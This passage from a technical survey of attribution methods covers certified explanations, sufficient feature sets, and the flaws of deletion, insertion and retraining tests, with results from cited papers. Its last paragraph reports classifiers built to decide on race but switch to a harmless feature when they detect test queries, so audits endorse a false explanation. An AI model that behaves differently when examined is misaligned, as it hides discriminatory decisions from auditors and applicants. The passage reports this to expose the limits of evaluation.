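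*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on Shapley values. It divides the possible sets of known features into groups and bounds the value function within each group. It adds these bounds up with the Shapley weights to bound every score, then splits the groups further until the bounds are tight enough. Interval bounds on gradients help choose which feature to split on.

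For a handwritten-digit image divided into 64 patches, the method found the exact scores in 34 seconds. There are $2^{64}$ sets of patches, but the method could treat many of them together because the value function was constant across them. On tabular data, it found exact scores for up to 25 features and bounds for up to 60, but it failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

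Here the model, the input, the removal rule and the background data stay fixed. The certificate proves that the calculation is accurate, which is useful for checking KernelSHAP and other estimators, but it can't make the scores robust. Boetius and colleagues use marginal removal or a baseline of zero. These rules give the two home-ownership models opposite scores, and the method would certify both.

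### Provably sufficient feature sets

Verification can also show that some features are enough to guarantee a prediction. A set $S$ is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same for every input $x'$ with

$$x'_j=x_j\ \text{ for } j\in S,\qquad |x'_j-x_j|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for all other } j.$$

A set of features $S$ is sufficient if, with the model and the features in $S$ fixed, the prediction provably never changes when the other features vary together within the limit. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a sufficient set minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A minimal set need not be the smallest. If a lender approves anyone who has a passport, or who has both a payslip and a bank statement, then an applicant with all three has two minimal sets, one with only the passport and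 one with the payslip and the bank statement.

The usual algorithm goes through the features one by one and uses a verifier to check whether each can vary, along with those already freed, without changing the prediction. Each check is NP-hard in general, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The order of the features also affects the size of the resulting explanation. Choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to identify.

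Freeing several features at once would save time, but checking each feature separately doesn't show that they can be freed together. If two features carry the same evidence, for instance, it may be safe to free either one but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by computing an upper limit on how much each feature could raise a rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by at least 3, and three pixels could narrow the gap by at most 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Together they can narrow it by at most 2.8, so the method can free all three. It then recomputes the limits and looks for more features to free.

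Experiments compared FAME with VeriX+, an established method, on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Each free pixel could change by 0.05 in the digit tests and by 0.01 in the traffic-sign tests.

| Network | Features kept by VeriX+ | Time | Features kept by FAME | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
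| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME was faster every time and found smaller sets for three of the four networks. Its sets are sufficient but may not be minimal, because its limits are approximate. A final run of VeriX+ can remove unnecessary features, but this raises the total time for the convolutional traffic-sign network to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues produced what they believe are the first explanations of this kind for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

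On larger networks, many verifier queries run out of time. Methods usually keep the feature in question in the sufficient set, which is safe but makes the set too large. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead sort the features into three groups. *Invariants* can vary without changing the class. For *counterfactuals*, the verifier found a change that alters the class, and for *unknowns* it ran out of time. The counterfactuals and unknowns together form a sufficient set. The method lets the unknowns vary in later queries, which makes class changes easier to find.

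The experiments used networks with about 230,000 nonlinear units. For handwritten digits, the usual approach kept 452 of 784 pixels after four hours per image and found no counterfactuals. The new approach kept 457 pixels after 74 minutes and identified 207 of them as counterfactuals. These averages cover only three images. Both explanations include more than half of the image, and which pixels count as counterfactuals depends partly on the order of the queries.

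### Which inputs the guarantees cover

The table shows which inputs each guarantee covers and which inputs the model has to process to produce that guarantee. It assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and, for MuS, a selection of 16 of 64 patches with $\lambda=1/4$.

| Certificate | Inputs covered | Inputs processed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level smoothing | All images within 0.10 of the original | Noisy images about 58 away from the original |
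| MuS | The selected patches plus at most two others, with the rest zero | Images with about 4 of 64 patches visible |
| Soft stability | A share of the images that show the selection and up to $r$ other patches | Random examples of those images |
| Sufficient set | All combinations of small changes to the free pixels | The whole region, through bounds |

An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so adding noise of 0.15 to each moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 58. The certified distance is 0.10, which, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the standard 256-level brightness scale. As with SmoothGrad, the certified map is stable because it pools results over many unrealistic images, so a change to the model that affected only noisy images could alter the map completely.

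A universal guarantee that no change in a region alters the class also holds for the realistic changes in that region, so including unrealistic inputs doesn't make it wrong. But one unrealistic counterexample is enough to keep a pixel in a sufficient set, which helps explain why the sets are so large. The region can also leave out ordinary variation. With $\epsilon=0.25$, it contains a digit covered in grey speckles but not the same digit shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift turns some black pixels white.

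A guarantee about a share of the inputs is weaker than one about all of them, because it may not hold for a particular subset. If 95% of partly blank images keep their class, the realistic images could all be among the 5% that don't.

### Restricting a certificate to realistic inputs

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that most work on formal explanations assumes that every input is possible. If the rules linking features are known, a verifier can exclude inputs that break them. The survey also reports that rules learned from training data led to smaller sufficient sets. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024), Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring such rules can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They propose three kinds of sufficient set that respect the rules and can be computed from the whole feature space or from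 a dataset.

In the home-ownership example, if all inputs are possible, the only minimal sufficient set for the model $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$ is the first column. If the columns must always agree, the second column is also a minimal sufficient set, because its value determines the first. The model $g=x_2$ then has the same two minimal sets. As with conditional removal, the explanations no longer depend on impossible records, but they also can't show which column the model uses.

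A universal guarantee is also sensitive to rare records. The second column is sufficient for $f$ exactly when the set of realistic inputs excludes the rare record $(0,1)$. Similarly, a rule learned from data may hold for every past applicant but fail for the next one.

Nobody has a list of rules that separates realistic photographs from other images. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) makes explicit that the definition of sufficiency works for any set of permitted values for the missing features. A generator is itself a network, so a verifier could in principle check the generator and classifier joined together, for every code in a chosen range. The proof would cover everything the generator can produce from those codes, but it would be harder to find because the combined network is larger.

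Sampling is easier to adapt because Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent draws with yes-or-no results, however the missing features are filled in. One can draw a random set of features to reveal, fill in the rest with a conditional generator instead of zeros, and check whether the class stays the same. With 185 independent draws, the estimated rate is again within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. The revealed features and generated values vary between draws, while the model, input, selection and generator stay fixed.

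How the hidden columns are filled in makes a large difference. The table gives the share of filled-in records for which $f=x_1$ still returns 1 when the input is $(1,1)$ and a person reveals only one column.

| Value for the missing column | First column selected | Second column selected |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0% |
| Drawn regardless of the other column | 100% | 50% |
| Drawn given the other column | 100% | 98% |

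All six figures are correct, but only the last row describes applicants whom the lender is likely to see.

MuS can also use realistic values for the hidden features. Its proof requires only a number between 0 and 1 for each set of visible features, and the average prediction over generated completions is such a number. The radius still cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, but the guarantee is now subject to sampling error because the average has to be estimated.

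The formula requires independent draws. If someone generates ten completions and reuses each about 18 times, the 185 results contain much less information than 185 independent draws would.

This kind of certificate holds only for the generator's output distribution. If the total variation distance between that distribution and the real conditional distribution is $d$ on average, the rate for real data can differ from the estimate by up to $0.1+d$. More draws reduce the sampling error of 0.1 but not $d$, which is hard to measure for photographs. A generator that always completes a dog's body with the most typical head could give a rate near 100%, even if the classifier fails on unusual dogs.

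Using real records avoids this problem when enough of them match. To certify the second ownership column, a lender could take 185 new applicants with a 1 in that column and check how often $f$ returns 1. About half of all applicants have a 1 there, so the lender would need about 370 records. The guarantee would apply to the real population if the new applicants are independent draws from it. Like averaging over matching records, this method fails when the selected features include an exact income, because too few records match.

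The same count can certify an attribution directly. Kiourti and colleagues already train generators to produce inputs similar to the explained one. One could generate 185 such neighbours independently, compute the attribution for each, and check whether the top-ranked feature is still the same. This would give a certified share of neighbours with a stable top feature, again for that generator only.

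## Tests of attributions that use out-of-distribution inputs

A stable attribution can still be wrong. To check whether the scores describe the model, researchers usually run a deletion test. They replace the highest-scoring features with a fixed value such as grey or zero, a few more at each step, and record the model's output for the predicted class. A fast fall counts in the explainer's favour. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scoring features first, so there a fast rise is good. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define both scores as averages over a set $Q$ of blanked fractions $q$:

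$$\text{deletion}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}f(x\text{ without its top }q),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}f(x\text{ without its bottom }q).$$

Most of these altered inputs lie outside the support of the data, so the tests share a weakness with the explainers they evaluate. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the output may fall because the removed features mattered, or only because the input no longer resembles the training data.

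### How a poor ranking can win

Suppose the two home-ownership columns always agree, and a third, independent column records whether an applicant has a steady job. When the ownership columns agree, a model predicts repayment with probability 0.8 for applicants with a job and 0.2 for applicants without one. When they disagree, it returns 0.05, an arbitrary result of training. The table shows two rankings for an applicant with a 1 in every column, using zero as the replacement value.

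| Ranking, highest first | Output after one deletion | After two | After three | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, ownership 1, ownership 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Ownership 1, job, ownership 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

On real records, the job column determines every prediction. Yet the ranking that puts an ownership column first scores better on the deletion test, because deleting that column creates an impossible record. The other ranking scores better on the insertion test.

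Similar reversals occur on real benchmarks. Using ResNet50 on ImageNet, Zhang and McMillan found that integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the methods they compared (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154). Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced different results about which method is most faithful.

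Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual complaint about out-of-distribution inputs needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, the output clearly fell because someone replaced the features. They object instead that training never determined how the model responds to such inputs. For example, suppose a language model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and the test replaces a word with a special mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, and because that token never appeared in training, the output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

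### Retraining on altered data

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), is to remove the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. In the lending example, if half the applicants have a job, and 80% of those with a job repay compared with 20% of those without, a model retrained without the job column is right 50% of the time. A model retrained without the first ownership column is still right 80% of the time. Retraining therefore gives the opposite result to the deletion test.

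Hooker and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features in this order without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (2019) reports an ImageNet test in which a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced with the average colour. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images modified in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy, so most of the drop came from the modified images being unlike the original training data.

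Retraining also changed the ranking of attribution methods. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative signals) had seemed to work in the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, they did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help either, but two of its variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients didn't lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone.

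The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one that the attribution explains. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues accept that the model is different, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. When accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant.

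Redundancy between correlated features is a serious problem for ROAR. In the original ownership table, the columns agree 98% of the time. Suppose the first column is also the label and the model is $f=x_1$. If we delete that column and retrain, the new model learns to use the second column and is right 98% of the time. ROAR would therefore rate the first column as having little importance, even though it is the only feature $f$ uses.

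### Clues in the shape of the gap

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer ranks the object's pixels highest, so the test removes them, but the position of the hole still shows which side the object was on. The retrained network therefore stays accurate, and the explainer scores badly.

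Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much class information the masks leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy for some attribution methods, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The proposed remedy fills in missing pixels so that their removal is hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for neighbours that share a side and 1/12 for diagonal neighbours. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the filled-in pixels.

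With a fixed fill-in colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the most important pixels were removed first had almost no correlation (−0.01, with retraining) with their ranking when the least important were removed first. The new fill-in raised this rank correlation to 0.61. For example, among four versions of integrated gradients, the one averaged over noisy copies was worst in one removal order and best in the other with the fixed colour, but best in both with the new fill-in. The new fill-in also raised the correlation between results with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining in their test, called ROAD, which reduces the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

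Tests that rank attributions consistently can still share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running ROAR and ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining left 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28%. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model. A model can easily compensate for isolated missing pixels, but a large hole can remove a whole bird. This suggests that ROAR gives better scores to maps that mark solid blocks for removal. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to their ROAR scores.

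### Blank patches and dropped patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and measured how this changed the predictions of a ResNet-50 that had not been retrained. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the picture.

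The same bias affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill-in colours. For the ResNet, the top features under two colours agreed barely more often than randomly selected features would.

They then ran a deletion test on four rankings of the patches: LIME's explanation of the ResNet itself, its explanation of the same architecture trained from a different random initialization, its explanation of a network with a different architecture, and a random ranking. Deleting patches in each of the four orders changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME's explanation of the ResNet from a random ranking.

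A Vision Transformer labels each patch with its position, so a test can leave patches out instead of painting them black. When patches were left out, the transformer usually kept its prediction or chose a related class, and the deletion test distinguished the four rankings. The transformer's own explanation did best, followed by the one from the other network with the same architecture. The ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

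Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out at random. After this training, the test also worked for the ResNet. Similar training barely changed the transformer's results.

### Training models to accept gaps

Hase and colleagues apply this kind of training to the model they want to explain. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words or word pieces, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing words.

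They also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models. The models performed best when a mask token replaced the words or when the attention mechanism ignored them. Averaging over realistic replacements from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This doesn't prove that realistic replacements are more out-of-distribution, since a plausible new word can also change the correct answer.

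Mask training can reverse the ranking of explainers. One test keeps only the top-ranked words and measures how much confidence the model loses, so a lower score is better. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, scored better than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 versus 20.0). For mask-trained models, LIME scored better than Anchors (27.1 versus 31.0). Hase and colleagues computed new explanations for the mask-trained models, so the reversal may reflect changes in the explanations as well as in the test.

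Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best, also shows how easily out-of-distribution inputs produce good scores. On SNLI it scored −1.5 for ordinary models, meaning the fragments it found made the models slightly more confident than the full text did. It scored 15.4 for mask-trained models, which were less confident on the fragments than on the full text.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and uses that copy for the test. The test deletes only a random part of what the explainer marks as important, and never more than the masks removed during fine-tuning.

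To check the test, they made five progressively noisier versions of an attribution map, which gave six maps with a known order of quality. The table gives the rank correlation between that order and the results of each deletion test for Grad-CAM maps, where −1 is perfect and +1 is exactly backwards.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
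| Random partial deletion | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Random partial deletion and fine-tuning | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, and only the full method got the order mostly right. When the tests removed the least important pixels first, all four ordered the maps correctly on both datasets. Zheng and colleagues blame ROAR's failure partly on leaked class information. ROAR's ranking on CIFAR-100 fits poorly with the bias towards smooth maps that Song and colleagues found, since adding noise makes a map less smooth and ROAR ranked the noisier maps higher. The bias may therefore depend on the kind of map.

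In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) turn the idea behind mask training into a formal requirement that a faithful attribution meet two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing a word. Validity means that the intervention belongs to a family that the model was trained on. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked words, so masking meets the validity condition. A deletion test that puts grey patches on the inputs of an ordinary image classifier does not, however good the score. The requirement doesn't rank explainers that pass valid tests.

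The random masks used in training may also not include the masks that an explainer produces. Each photograph in Jain and colleagues' experiments has 196 patches. If training hides a random half of them, it hides all of a given block of 20 neighbouring patches in fewer than one image in a million, but a good explainer might remove exactly that block. Zheng and colleagues' random partial deletion reduces this mismatch.

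Mask training also brings back the dispute over conditional removal. Suppose a lender trains a model on complete and partly masked ownership records, with the first column as the label. When the first column is hidden and the second is 1, the best prediction is 0.98, the conditional average that a surrogate network learns. Deleting the first column then lowers the output only from 1 to 0.98, even though the model relies on that column whenever it's visible. The model's response to a missing feature is no longer arbitrary, but it now measures how well the other features can replace the missing one.

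### A different route through the network

Even when a model classifies a partly blank image correctly, it may do so for a different reason than with the full image. Zhang and McMillan tested this by searching directly for the attribution map with the best insertion score. On ImageNet with ResNet50, their optimised maps scored 0.849, while the best existing method scored 0.566. The optimised maps were fragmented and noisy, and their deletion scores were the worst of all the methods.

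To see whether the high score relied on the network's normal computation, they looked at the channels of a late layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For the complete image, they switched off the most important remaining channel again and again, until the probability of the predicted class had fallen below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

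$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{normal insertion score}}.$$

A $\rho$ near 1 means that the restored pixels produce the prediction without the channels that originally supported it. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels gave a $\rho$ of about 0.995, so a low $\rho$ isn't just the result of damaging the network.

| Method (ImageNet, ResNet50) | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ |
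|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimised, with activations kept close to normal | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The optimised maps kept 82% of their score without the usual channels. In a related check, the same kind of optimisation started from a black image and got ResNet50 to predict a requested class 97% of the time, although the image contained no evidence for that class. The last row of the table shows the results with a filter that blocks any search step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the complete image. The filter removes most of the gain in insertion score and returns $\rho$ to its usual range.

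This diagnostic rules out the method that appeared best but barely changes the order of the established methods, whose values of $\rho$ for ResNet50 lie between 0.38 and 0.46. It can also miss the problem. For VGG16, one version of the filter had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424, yet its search still produced the requested class from a black image 95% of the time. For a transformer, the researchers masked patches instead of channels, and the optimised maps scored 0.453, slightly lower than two established methods.

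A third check compares the activations themselves. The optimised maps changed their size the most, but integrated gradients changed their direction more than the optimised maps did. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every insertion step changes the internal activations and that $\rho$ has no threshold above which an explanation is wrong. They didn't test whether less revealing fill-ins, such as Rong and colleagues', would prevent the rerouting.

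### Deletion scores and robustness

A deletion test uses one model and one explained input, so it can't measure how an attribution would respond to a change in either. It can even penalise an attribution for being robust. Suppose the ownership columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree. At $(1,1)$, baseline Shapley with reference $(0,0)$ gives the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ opposite scores, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, even though they make the same prediction for every applicant. Deleting each model's top-scored column immediately reduces its output to 0, so both attributions get a perfect deletion score of 0.

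Conditional Shapley gives both models $(0.25,0.25)$. If we break the tie at random, we delete the unused column first half the time, and the output then stays at 1 for one of the two steps, so the average deletion score is 0.25. Any method that ranks the columns the same way for both models also averages 0.25 over the two, because its ranking is right for only one of $f$ and $g$.

The deletion test also favours explainers that use the same fill-in values as the test. In the example with the job column, occlusion with zeros gives the job a score of 0.60 and each ownership column 0.75, so it ranks an ownership column first. It can then score best on the deletion test, which queries the model on the same impossible record.

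A deletion score is more informative when compared with the score of a random ranking that uses the same fill-in. If the two are similar, as they were for Jain and colleagues' ResNet, the out-of-distribution inputs may be hiding any real difference between the rankings. If the model has learned to handle missing features and the explainer's ranking clearly outperforms the random one, the removed features probably carried information that the model couldn't recover from the rest. This is evidence about what the model uses, but it doesn't limit how much the attribution scores could change.

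Deliberate deception is harder to detect. Slack and colleagues' race-based classifiers base their decisions on race but switch to a harmless feature when they detect an altered record. Suppose such a classifier would approve an applicant under either rule. It still approves the applicant when the test deletes race, because it switches to the harmless feature, but it no longer does so when the test deletes the harmless feature. The deletion test then supports the false explanation that the decision depended on the harmless feature, because the classifier treats the test's queries just as it treats the explainer's.
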